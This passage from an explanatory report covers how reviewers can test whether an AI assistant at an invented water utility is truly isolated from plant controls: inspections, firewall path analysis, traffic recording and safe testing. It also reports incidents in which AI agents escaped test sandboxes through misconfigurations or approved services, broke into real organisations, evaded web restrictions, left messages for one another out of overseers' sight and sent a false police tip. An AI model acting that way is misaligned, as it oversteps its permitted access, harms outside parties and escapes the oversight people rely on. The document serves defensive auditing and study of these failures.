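The percentages above apply only if the modems are present and switched on when the inspectors arrive. If each of the three hidden modems is connected only one day in four, the chance that 20 random visits find at least one falls from 42% to about 12%. Visiting all 120 locations once would raise it only to 58%. Adding visits is therefore a poor way to find a part-time link. Invoices, visitor logs, the modem supplier's records, seals and permanent sensors can cover the days between visits.

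Inspectors can also overlook a device that is right in front of them. A modem may be a chip inside a controller, or it may share a box with equipment that belongs there. If inspectors recognise a modem on only 80% of the visits where there is one, the 42% drops to 35%. It would help to test the team by having a colleague hide a few harmless devices at a training site and counting how many the team finds.

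Some equipment is off limits to inspectors. Opening a live electrical cabinet or entering a chlorine store may be too dangerous, and the utility may not be able to stop a pump that a hospital depends on. SANS recommends filling such gaps by recording network traffic. The inspectors' notes should name each cabinet they didn't open, so that readers don't assume they saw the whole station.

Site visits also don't cover the communication lines outside a facility. A cable from a pumping station may run through a phone company's equipment for miles before it reaches the control room. Inspectors can confirm where the cable leaves the station and where a cable enters the control room, but they can't see who else has access in between. *Securing Grid Communications Infrastructure*, a brief on the North American power grid, warns that communications equipment beyond a facility's electronic perimeter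 remains largely unregulated.

### Signals that cross an air gap

Every working computer gives off a little radio noise, heat, sound and light. In laboratory tests, malicious software has varied these emissions to send data to a nearby device without a cable or ordinary radio link between the two machines.

Air gaps can still provide real protection, although people sometimes cite this research to claim that none do. The attacker must first get malicious software onto the isolated computer and then needs a receiver close to it, and data usually moves slowly. Most of the demonstrations send data out of the isolated computer, which is a serious threat to secrets but less of a concern for a water company worried about its pumps. To change a pump's speed, an attacker has to get commands in, and a computer won't act on commands sent as faint sounds or heat unless it already has software that detects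 them.

Inspectors therefore usually give these signals lower priority than ordinary undocumented links. Anyone who installed the software probably used a USB drive, a laptop or a supplier's update, all of which inspectors already check. The NRC asked Sandia National Laboratories a more practical question about what could go wrong if a plant itself added wireless devices to a critical network isolated by an air gap or a data diode.

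The order might change for a military site or a facility where the isolated computer holds valuable secrets. At a water utility, keeping office computers out of the rooms that hold control computers is a sensible precaution, and it also makes it harder to plug a cable into the wrong machine.

### What the inspectors find at the utility

The inspections take 18 working days: one at the main site, seven at the 14 stations with known modems, and ten at the other 20 stations, of which 15 are flagged.

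All 14 modems are where the manufacturer said they would be. Each is cabled to the pump controller, which is also cabled to the control network, so each modem provides a way into the network that bypasses the firewall. At location 57 the SIM card is in use, which rules out the innocent explanation that the phone bill was for a card left in a drawer. The inspectors find no modems at the 20 other stations. If three had been hidden among the 30 flagged stations, the chance of missing all of them would have been about 11%.

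At the main site, the only cable between the business and control networks runs through the firewall, as the diagram shows. In the workshop, though, one of the utility's nine engineering laptops has joined the office Wi-Fi eleven times since June, according to its connection history. An engineer used the connection to download manuals. The agreed definition of "the control system" includes these laptops, so part of the control system was on the same network as the assistant's server for some of the claim period.

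None of the nine laptops holds a file that the assistant produced. The reviewer moves the statement on files from "no evidence" to "not refuted", noting that contractors had taken their laptops with them and that someone could have deleted a file. The visit weakened the network statement, but the inspectors have shown only that two physical routes exist, not that the assistant's server could have sent anything along either one.

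## Auditing the network

A network audit is needed to find out whether the assistant's server could have sent anything through the 14 modems, the laptop that joined the office Wi-Fi, or the firewall.

Auditors have four methods: reading the network devices' settings, computing every path those settings permit, recording the traffic that actually flows, and sending test traffic to see what gets through. It makes sense to use them in that order because sending test traffic, unlike reading a settings file, can stop a pump.

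### Reading the device settings

The auditor needs the settings of every device that forwards or blocks traffic, including firewalls, routers, switches, Wi-Fi controllers and the gateways that staff use to log in from home. People tend to forget the switches, but one switch often carries several virtual networks (VLANs) that only its settings keep apart. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns that operators can misconfigure VLANs, and that overly permissive rules can undermine the intended isolation.

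Firewall rules are easy to misread. Most firewalls work down the list and apply the first rule that matches, so a rule that blocks office computers from the pump controllers does nothing if a rule above it admits them. Rules also often refer to named groups, and an auditor can't tell what such a rule allows without opening the group. A rule that lets "plant support" connect to controllers will admit a whole office floor if someone has added that floor to the group.

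Many firewalls count how often each rule has matched. If a rule has matched nothing in a year, the auditor can ask why it is still there.

The invented utility's firewall has 400 rules. The auditor opens every group, checks the order of the rules, and finds none that lets the assistant's server contact a pump controller or anything else in the control network.

The firewall's settings are good evidence of how the utility had configured it on the day the auditor read them. They aren't evidence that the firewall enforces its rules correctly, since its software may have a fault. They also give little evidence of what the rules permit in combination.

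### Three permitted hops

To find routes made of several rules, the auditor treats the network as a graph. Each machine is a point, and an arrow runs from one machine to another if the settings permit the first to open a connection to the second. The assistant's server can reach a controller if a chain of arrows joins them. The search is mechanical:

1. Start a list that contains only the assistant's server.
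2. Add every machine that any machine on the list may connect to.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.
4. Check whether the list contains any part of the control system.

At the invented utility, three connections turn out to matter.

| Permitted connection | Why the utility allows it | What an auditor would say about it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's server to database server | The assistant reads the copied sensor readings there | Fine, both machines are on the business network |
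| Database server to historian | After an outage, the database server fetches the hours of readings it missed | Fine, it has nothing to do with the assistant |
| Historian to pump controllers | The historian collects readings from the pumps | Fine, both are on the control network |

The first round of the search adds the database server to the list, the second adds the historian, and the third adds the pump controllers. The agreed definition of "the control system" includes the historian, so the search reaches the control system in the second round, which is a problem for the utility.

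An auditor who checks the rules one at a time will pass all three. A search for the assistant's server finds only its connection to the database. Whoever approved the database's connection to the historian was thinking about outages, possibly years before the utility bought an assistant. A rule-by-rule check would find no mistake in any of these approvals.

A path on the graph may still be unusable. To follow this one, the assistant, or someone steering it, would have to make the database server open a connection of the assistant's choosing, which depends on the permissions of the assistant's account. The historian would also need to be able to change a controller's settings, not just read them. That is often possible, because many older industrial protocols carry readings and commands over the same kind of connection. CISA notes that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption,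 so a controller usually won't verify who sent a command.

Path computation therefore tends to raise false alarms. That is probably the right way to err when checking an isolation claim, but a list of 900 theoretical paths is of little use. It's better to start with the shortest paths and those that cross between the two networks.

The 2026 guidance offers several ways to break the chain. NCSC recommends copying the historian through a one-way transfer to a second historian in a buffer network, and letting business systems query only the copy. That would remove the arrow from the database server to the real historian. NCSC also describes deep packet inspection, in which a firewall examines the contents of each message and can distinguish a request to read a value from a command to change one. The utility could use this on the historian's connections to the pumps.

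CISA wants operators to keep enforcing segmentation as a policy after they design the network. It also advises against connecting the login systems of the business and control networks. If the two networks share a login server, the auditor should draw an arrow from that server to every machine that accepts its login decisions.

### The research behind path computation

Following the arrows is easy, but working out where to draw them is harder. A firewall typically filters packets using 104 bits of each header, which hold two addresses, two port numbers and the protocol. That allows 2^104 combinations, or about 2 × 10^31. Trying them all at a billion per second would take roughly 640 trillion years.

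Peyman Kazemian, George Varghese and Nick McKeown got around this in 2012 with a method called header space analysis. It handles headers in large sets instead of one at a time. Each device becomes a function that takes the set of headers arriving at it and returns the set that it lets out, with any changes it makes to them. If traffic passes through a switch S and then a firewall F, the headers that can arrive at the far end are

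F(S(H))

where H is the set of all headers that the sender could produce. If the result is empty for every route between two machines, no packet can get from one to the other, whatever it contains. The researchers' program checked reachability between two parts of Stanford University's main network in 13 seconds.

Header space analysis starts from the forwarding tables that devices are using. Batfish, an open-source tool that Ari Fogel and colleagues introduced in 2015, works out the tables from the devices' configuration files, so an engineer can check a change before making it.

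Cloud companies now offer this kind of analysis as a product. Amazon Web Services' Reachability Analyzer, for example, uses a customer's settings to work out whether one cloud machine can connect to another, without sending any packets. Some electric utilities use NP-View, which grew out of research at the University of Illinois, to map what their firewalls permit. The analysis is easier for a cloud provider, which already holds every device's settings in one place, than for a water utility, which has to gather them from pumping stations and may have some equipment too old for the tool to read.

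These tools trace individual packets. In the invented utility, the database server and the historian each receive one connection and start another, so a packet analysis would correctly find that no packet from the assistant's server can reach a pump controller. To find indirect paths, the auditor has to treat each connection the tool reports as an arrow, then search for chains of arrows from the assistant to a controller.

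A computed result covers only the devices whose settings the auditor collected. At the utility, the auditor collected settings from 126 of 140 devices: the switches at all 120 locations, four more switches at the main site, the firewall and the Wi-Fi controller. The other 14 are the manufacturer's modems. The manufacturer won't release their settings, so the audit relies on a letter in which it states that the modems accept connections only from its own support network.

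The result also applies only to one moment. The utility changed its firewall rules nine times between June and November, so the auditor has to run the search on all ten versions.

### Recording live traffic

The auditor attaches a sensor that copies network traffic, then checks the copy for connections between the assistant's side and the control system. This can catch problems that the settings don't reveal, such as a firewall that passes traffic it should block or a cable that nobody declared.

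Auditors can collect the traffic by having a switch copy it to a spare port, which requires changing the switch's settings, or by inserting a passive tap into the cable. According to CISA, a tap adds no load to the network and doesn't change the switch's settings. Someone has to unplug the cable briefly to install it.

CISA suggests concentrating sensors where the control network meets business or outside systems, since putting them on every part of a network may cost too much. That suits most purposes, but those sensors would miss traffic between a modem and the pump controller beside it, which doesn't pass through the main site. To monitor that traffic, the auditor would need a sensor at each of the 14 stations.

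The auditor then has to decide how long to record. Suppose a vendor's link opens at random times, once in 30 days on average. In t days it opens t/30 times on average, and for events that happen at random the chance of seeing none is e^(−t/30). The chance of catching at least one opening is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−t/30)

A 14-day recording gives a probability of 1 − e^(−14/30), or about 37%. To reach 95%, the auditor needs e^(−t/30) to be 0.05, so the recording must last t = 30 × ln 20, or about 90 days.

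| Days of recording | Chance of catching the link |
|---|---|
| 7 | 21% |
| 14 | 37% |
| 30 | 63% |
| 60 | 86% |
| 90 | 95% |

Suppose an audit records no connections for 14 days. By the same formula, it can rule out with 95% confidence only links that open more often than about once every five days.

Real vendor connections aren't random, which can make them easier or harder to detect. If the vendor connects on a fixed 30-day cycle, a 14-day recording has a 14/30, or 47%, chance of catching it, and a 30-day recording is certain to. If the vendor connects only when a pump breaks, the auditor could wait a year to see a connection. The vendor, or an insider who knows about the recording, could also wait to connect until the sensor is gone.

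Auditors should look for existing records before waiting for new ones. The phone bill at location 57 showed the July connection at no cost and covered a whole year. NCSC recommends that operators open links only when they need them, which would leave a request on file each time. It also mentions that operators sometimes switch off monitoring rules during maintenance to reduce false alarms. Vendors tend to connect during maintenance, so the auditor's sensor should stay on then.

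Even when a recorded connection is encrypted, the auditor can usually see which machines communicated, when, and how much they sent. A transfer of 900 megabytes to a pump controller in one afternoon needs an explanation even if nobody can read it. To read the content, the utility would have to decrypt the traffic in transit, and NCSC cautions that anyone who compromises the device doing this can read or alter everything that passes through it. For a short audit, asking for the logs at each end of the connection is safer, though CISA notes that old control equipment often keeps very few.

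Recording also can't reveal a path that is open but unused. If the assistant never tries to make the database server contact the historian, a recording of 14 or 90 days would show nothing wrong.

### Sending test traffic

The most direct check is to try to connect to the control system from the assistant's server. If the connection succeeds, the server is not isolated, whatever its settings suggest. If it fails, the auditor knows only that this kind of traffic, from this machine to this address, did not get through at that moment. People usually take a failed connection to show more than that. Auditors broaden the finding by trying many kinds of traffic and many addresses.

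Tests can be dangerous when they reach industrial controllers. A port scan, for example, sends connection requests to a large number of ports to see which ones answer. This barely affects an office computer, but an old pump controller may have a slow processor, little memory and network software designed to communicate with only two or three known machines. A burst of requests can use up its memory or take processor time from the control program, and the controller may freeze or restart. Sending malformed messages is even riskier than scanning ports.

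In a 2005 guide to testing industrial systems, Sandia National Laboratories collected examples of network tests that disrupted operations. A sweep to see which machines would respond caused a 9-foot robotic arm on standby to swing 180 degrees. Another sweep froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In a third case, consultants testing a gas company's office network strayed into the part connected to its control system, and the company couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours. This equipment is now decades old, but a water utility may well run controllers from the same period. CISA still warns that typical active scanning may knock a legacy device offline, and advises against it without deep knowledge of the system.

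Auditors have several safer options:

- **A test copy.** The utility sets up a spare controller of the same model and software version on a bench, and the auditor scans that. The results show how the controller behaves but not what the real network permits.
- **A stand-in.** The auditor plugs a laptop into the control network and sends traffic to it from the assistant's server. This tests the firewall without touching a controller, but a rule that applies only to one controller's address would not be tested.
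- **A maintenance window.** The auditor tests a real controller while its pump is stopped, the tanks are full and a technician is standing next to it.
- **Normal queries.** CISA considers active scanning possible with newer equipment, or through the equipment's own industrial protocols.
- **Existing indexes.** Some companies continually scan the internet and publish what they find. NCSC suggests that operators look up their own addresses in these indexes and, where appropriate, those of third parties that provide connections. The auditor could look up the addresses of the 14 modems without sending them anything.

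A passive tap is safer than any test, but it shows only the traffic that flows while it is in place. For the invented utility, the auditor tests on a stand-in and during a maintenance window, and doesn't scan any controller that is running a pump.

Test results are most useful when the auditor compares them with the computed paths. If a connection succeeds even though the computation ruled it out, some device is missing from the map or isn't following its settings. If a connection fails even though the computation allowed it, there may be a protective setting that the auditor didn't know about, or the target may have been switched off.

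### How US electricity auditors do it

The US grid security standards, which NERC writes and FERC approves, rely heavily on settings review. One of them, CIP-005, applies to control systems that have a medium or high impact on the grid. The operator must define an electronic perimeter around those systems, record a reason for each kind of access it permits across the perimeter, and deny all other access by default. An auditor can go through the firewall's rules and ask for the reason behind each one.

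The invented utility's three connections would probably survive this, since each has a genuine reason. Sampling makes an auditor even less likely to notice the chain, whereas path computation covers every rule. If the connections correspond to three of 400 rules and the auditor picks 40 at random, the chance that the sample includes all three is (40 × 39 × 38) / (400 × 399 × 398), which is less than one in a thousand.

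CIP-010, the standard that requires regular vulnerability assessments, addresses the danger of active tests. It lets operators of the highest-impact systems run the active assessment required every three years in a test environment, but they must document how that environment differs from the real one. This requirement is worth copying because test results apply to the plant only to the extent that the test environment resembles it.

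FERC has led some audits itself each year since fiscal year 2016. Its *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes how staff request data and hold calls about it before making virtual and on-site visits. During the visits, they interview the company's specialists, watch them demonstrate their procedures, and inspect equipment in the field. They also check whether policies, emails, logs and other documents are valid, and for some requirements they examine a sample.

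In the 2025 audits, FERC staff found that most of the companies' security processes met the mandatory requirements, but potential violations and security risks remained. The audits are not public and the report doesn't name companies, so an outsider can't learn from it how often a network check fails.

Several of FERC's findings concern companies that assessed their systems one at a time. The rules are stricter for control centres that could do more damage to the grid, and one that runs 1,500 megawatts or more of generation counts as medium impact. Some companies had left small generators, such as those on local distribution lines, out of the total. FERC's staff found more than 500 small generators under one operator, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes. A company that mistakenly rates its control centre as low impact avoids CIP-005's perimeter rules.

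FERC staff observed companies running small generators and large power plants from the same physical control centre with the same personnel, and concluded that this did not meet the standard's principles of physical segmentation. They had already advised companies in their 2024 lessons to treat control centres at one site as a single control centre, even if network settings separate them. A reviewer of an AI system could reasonably apply the same reasoning to two networks run by one team with one set of passwords.

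The 2026 audits found a problem similar to the one at the water utility, where each of the three hops looked acceptable on its own. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultancy's account of FERC staff's 13 October report, describes affiliates and outside companies that controlled generation for several operators from one place. Each operator rated its own systems low impact, but together the systems met the medium-impact criteria.

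In FERC's 2026 report, auditors also found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the security standards cover. The companies generally controlled them but varied in how they handled the tools' access. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* says that FERC's examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and that FERC connected them to the requirements for granting, reviewing and revoking access.

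A settings review may not reveal changes to such a tool. Ampyx Cyber notes that a vendor can update a model without altering anything in the configuration baseline that CIP-010 requires. New connectors are also easy to miss because the vendor may add them to software the company has already approved. An auditor who draws the AI tool on the graph should therefore get its current list of connections from the running system.

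Small sites have had lighter network rules, which NERC has sought to tighten. In December 2024, it proposed new controls for low-impact systems, including authentication of remote users and detection of malicious communications to or between the sites (Federal Register, 2026). NERC said it was concerned about a coordinated attack through many low-impact systems. A water utility with 120 small stations on one control network has a similar weakness, although these standards don't apply to it.

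Across several years of audits, FERC has called for regular reviews of firewall rules and consistent monitoring of changes to settings, according to GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs*. FERC also stresses that a policy isn't enough without evidence of what staff actually do.

### When the settings were prepared for the auditor

All the computed results depend on settings files, which the utility's own administrators usually supply. An administrator could remove an embarrassing rule, export the file, and then restore the rule. They might also send last year's file, or one they had edited to make it easier to read, without meaning to mislead.

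The remedy is for the auditor to collect the settings independently. If the auditor only watches an administrator run the export, the administrator still chooses the device and the command. For an independent collection, the auditor:

1. Chooses which devices to read and when, without giving the list in advance.
2. Connects to each device directly, using a temporary account that can read settings but not change them.
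3. Takes both copies of the settings where a device keeps two, one that it is using now and one that it will load after a restart. A difference between them means that somebody made a change without saving it, which is what a temporary clean-up would look like.
4. Compares the result with older backups, preferably from a server that the network team doesn't manage.
5. Comes back unannounced some weeks later and collects everything again.

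To keep the settings from being stolen, the auditor can run the analysis at the utility's offices on a computer that stays there, and take away only the list of paths. The utility should delete the temporary account the same day.

Independent collection still can't find devices that are on nobody's list, such as the modems. It also depends on the devices reporting accurately. An intruder who has taken over a firewall could make it display rules it doesn't follow, and test traffic is the best way to catch that.

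### What the audit finds at the utility

The auditor collects the settings from the 126 devices over four days. The settings match the files the utility supplied, and the older backups match the firewall's change history. All ten versions of the rules allow the connection from the database server to the historian, so the three-hop path was open throughout the claim period. The firewall's log shows that the database server used the connection 31 times, each time shortly after an outage.

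The auditor then places a laptop on the control network as a stand-in and tries to contact it from the assistant's server. The firewall blocks every attempt, as its rules require. During a maintenance window, a harmless query from the database server reaches the historian. A 14-day recording at the main site shows the assistant's server connecting to the database server every hour and to nothing in the control network.

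It is less clear whether the assistant could have reached the modems. The utility's firewall lets any office server open web pages, including the manufacturer's support website, so the assistant's server could at least have reached the login page. Whether it could have gone further depends on its ability to find a password and on the 14 sets of settings that the manufacturer has not released.

The Wi-Fi controller's settings allow office servers to contact machines on the Wi-Fi, including the laptop. The laptop's own firewall refuses incoming connections, but nobody can show that it did so on all eleven occasions, and the Wi-Fi logs go back only 30 days.

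The utility can now truthfully say that no rule let the assistant's server connect directly to the control system. But the statement it signed also covers connections through another machine, and the audit found a permitted route through the database server. The reviewer leaves the network statement as "unsupported" because connections that the database server opens on its own don't refute it. The statement would be refuted if the assistant could make the database server open a connection to the control system.

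## Testing what the AI system can reach

An auditor can't tell from firewall settings whether the assistant could make the database server open a connection to the control system, because that depends on what the assistant's tools and account allow. The network audit treated the assistant's server like any other office machine, but an AI system that can take actions also works through services. It requests readings from a database or writes a record, and another machine or a person then acts on the result. All of this can happen over connections the auditor has already approved.

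An AI system also uses its access less predictably than ordinary software. A program that copies readings every hour does the same thing each time, so it may leave an unneeded permission unused for years. A language model with a task and a set of tools picks its own steps and may try another route when the first one fails. The reviewer therefore has to test everything the access allows, including actions staff have never seen the system take.

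### What to examine

| What to examine | What the reviewer asks | At the invented utility |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and connectors (a connector is a ready-made link to another service, such as email) | What can each one read, write or start? | One tool queries the copied sensor readings and another drafts work orders |
| Accounts and keys | What does each login allow, and what other logins could the AI system find? | One account, plus any password in a record that the account can read |
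| Approved services | Which services may the AI system contact? | The copied readings, the work-order database and, because the firewall allows it, any public web page |
| What those services can contact in turn | Would a service fetch or send something on the AI system's behalf? | The database server can open a connection to the historian |

A tool and the account it uses often have different limits. A tool that offers only "create a draft" may log in with an account that can edit every record in the database. The assistant can then do no more than create drafts, but only as long as the tool has no flaws and the vendor adds no new functions to it.

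### How to run the test

The reviewer attempts harmless connections from the AI system's own environment, using the same server, account, software version and settings. Attempts from the reviewer's laptop would show only what the laptop can reach.

1. List the tools, accounts and approved services from the running system, and compare the list with the vendor's.
2. Write down which attempts should succeed and which should fail. At least one should succeed, because if everything fails the test itself may be broken.
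3. Try to connect to places the AI system shouldn't reach, such as a stand-in machine on the control network. Close each connection without sending a command.
4. Ask each tool for something outside its job, using dummy records.
5. Check whether each approved service will contact another machine on request. The reviewer can set up a harmless machine for this and watch whether anything arrives.
6. Search the records that the account can read for passwords and keys. Ask the owner of each one whether it still works instead of trying it.
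7. On a copy with no link to the plant, give the AI system a task it can't finish, such as a question about readings that don't exist, and watch where it looks next.
8. Record the date, the versions and every result. Repeat the test before the AI system goes into use and after each change to its model, tools, account or approved services.

The reviewer runs steps 3 to 6 by using the account directly, without the language model. If the model declines to open a page because its instructions forbid it, the reviewer has seen the rule work, but the path to the page still exists.

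Asking the AI system what it can reach does not replace these tests, because the system may only repeat what its instructions say. AI developers learned this in 2026, when several of their own isolation claims proved false. Those cases happened in test environments, not in infrastructure plants, and none of the companies reported an AI system reaching plant equipment.

### Models that were told they had no internet access

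Developers test how well a model can hack with capture-the-flag exercises, in which it has to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes runs in which the company's model, Claude, was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, although the test environment was connected to the internet. In six runs Claude got into the systems of real organisations, mostly by basic means such as weak passwords.

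Anthropic found the six runs, which made up three incidents, by reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Until that review, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the testing company that built the environment, knew the connection was open. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The sentence in the prompt was an isolation claim that everyone relied on and apparently nobody had checked from inside the environment. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it later advised outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the environment, and phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet")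 rather than as claims about the environment. A reviewer who finds "You do not have access to the control system" in an assistant's instructions should likewise treat it as a claim to test.

Anthropic's July count was too low because its first list of runs that could have had internet access was incomplete, like the utility's diagram that left out the modems. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigator, the company found a set that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. That brought the total to seven runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

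Meta and OpenAI also had incidents at the same testing company, Irregular. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*. The model broke into an outside company and changed that company's internal systems. Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reports that Irregular attributed this to the same environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had exploited a real website during an Irregular evaluation.

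These failures may all come from one company's mistake, so they should not be counted as independent. They are still concerning, because three developers trusted one supplier's setup. A reviewer who finds a fault in a supplier's product at one water company should ask where else the supplier has installed it.

### The barrier that failed at OpenAI

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a security incident in a joint notice with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). Here, by contrast, the barrier was real. OpenAI ran its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. The sandboxes could contact an approved internal service that downloaded software packages from the internet and supplied them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that AI agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to make it send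 requests for them. The agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. A simple attempt to open a web page from inside it would presumably have failed, as intended, and a reviewer might have marked the environment as isolated. The reviewer would have had a better chance of finding the route out by asking what the package service could contact, because OpenAI had deliberately given that service internet access. On the auditor's graph, the agents' route through the service to the internet has the same shape as the route from the assistant through the database server to the historian. Knowing about the agents' route wouldn't have revealed the unknown flaws, but it would have shown that only the service's own software stood between the agents and the internet.

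In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not learn how significant this was. OpenAI blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the package service and resumed the evaluations. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had internet access again on 8 July, the same day as the rebuild. Because a repair changes the service, the whole test needs to be repeated afterwards, including the attempts that the repair was not meant to affect.

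A second isolation claim failed at the same time. OpenAI intended most of its agents to work separately, but they left messages for one another in the package service. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated at OpenAI's offices over six days and published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary with the same title, that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned message board.

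The investigation was independent, but OpenAI chose the period it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excludes the first unintended internet access, on 26 May, and the weeks afterwards when somebody could have caught it. For its own incidents, Anthropic signed an extendable eight-week agreement with METR that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

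METR had already recorded 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents include faked results and agents that acted against a user's intentions, so not all of them are failures of isolation.

### What sampling would have found

Reviewers often check records by sampling, so it is worth working out how sampling would have done on Anthropic's runs. Suppose a reviewer had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random. The chance that any one of the six affected runs fell outside the sample is about 140,006/141,006, or 0.9929. The chance that all six did is roughly

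0.9929⁶ ≈ 0.958

so the sample would have contained an affected run only about 4% of the time. With 10,000 runs the chance is about 36%, and to reach 95% the reviewer would have to read around 55,000. Reading also takes longer than it sounds, since each of the affected runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work by the model.

The 4% is the chance of finding one of the intrusions. The chance of noticing that the internet was reachable may well have been higher, because a model could have opened a real web page in a run that did no damage. The sample could not have included the seventh run if, as seems likely, that run was never on the list of 141,006.

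A direct connection test is far more efficient here. In an affected environment, one request to an ordinary public web page should have succeeded and shown the open route before any model started work. But the test has to run in the right environment. If a testing company had 40 environments and three were open, a reviewer who tested ten at random would miss all three about 41% of the time: (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38). Each attempt takes seconds, so it makes more sense to test all 40, and to retest an environment whenever someone rebuilds it.

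Sampling is still useful for learning things that a connection test can't show, such as what an AI system does when a task goes wrong. A sample of failed or unusually long runs would probably be more useful for this than a random one. Of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. This is also why the test includes an impossible task for the assistant.

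### Restrictions on ordinary tasks

The intrusions happened in exercises where the developers told a model to attack a target, with the public product's safeguards switched off. Anthropic says cybersecurity evaluations are unusually likely to produce this kind of behaviour. The frequency of the intrusions is therefore weak evidence of how often a maintenance assistant would go beyond its task.

There is some evidence from more ordinary work in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The company lists four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites, some of which belong to US government agencies:

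- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form that it shouldn't have submitted
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier intrusions. In most of these cases Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish the task as given, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

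In two cases Claude Mythos 5 reached paid data with access tokens that a public website gives to its visitors. An inventory of the model's accounts would not have listed these tokens, because nobody had issued them to the model. In the third case, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, 72 days later. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, US officials told reporters on the day of the report that developers must now notify the parties affected by such incidents.

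An AI system can use a public form to send text to someone who may act on it, even though the form looks harmless on a network diagram and produces ordinary web traffic.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is stronger than a better-worded instruction, and a reviewer can test it with a single connection attempt.

### Operational error or growing capability

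One reading of these events is that people made ordinary mistakes. Irregular left a connection open, and Anthropic failed to check. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model (a harness is the software that runs a model and its tools). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* was later corrected to note that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". The other cases at Irregular fit this reading, and so does a later search of Anthropic's recent internal evaluations, which found several misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise outside the sandbox, and the company found no case of a model breaking through the barrier itself.

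OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that its models are now powerful and persistent enough to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless sufficient safeguards stop them. If so, a barrier that held against one model may fail against the next, even if its settings have not changed.

The two readings mostly answer different questions, namely why a route existed and why the model used it. After looking more closely at the second question, Anthropic in September withdrew its strong claim that Claude had attacked real targets because it took them for part of the simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning and recklessness. An operational mistake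 created the route, but a less persistent model might not have used it.

The operational explanation is the encouraging one for reviewers, because operational mistakes are common and easy to find. The reviewer tests the connection, checks that the settings match the claim, and asks who else uses the same supplier. If all the 2026 failures had been operational mistakes, a careful test before each use would have dealt with most of them.

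If capability is the problem, a passed test shows only that these attempts, with this model, failed on this date. The reviewer then has to ask whether there is a second barrier behind the first, and whether anybody would notice if the first failed. Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. Removing services that the AI system doesn't need also makes sense, since every approved service adds software that may have an unknown flaw.

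Changing the model can greatly change how an AI system behaves, even when everything around the model stays the same. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests with deliberate internet access, so the tests did not involve an isolation claim. In 10 of its 122 evaluations, agents took unauthorised action on the open internet, according to Eastern Eye. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic later replayed one of these runs from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. A test of how the assistant behaves should therefore count only for the model version it was run on.

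Testers can also use the AI system to look for weaknesses. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model first analyse the sandbox's configuration and then try to get out, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. At a plant, it should run on a separate copy that has no connection to any equipment. Even on a close copy, the model may behave differently in a test. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and the company is cautious about applying those results to the real world.

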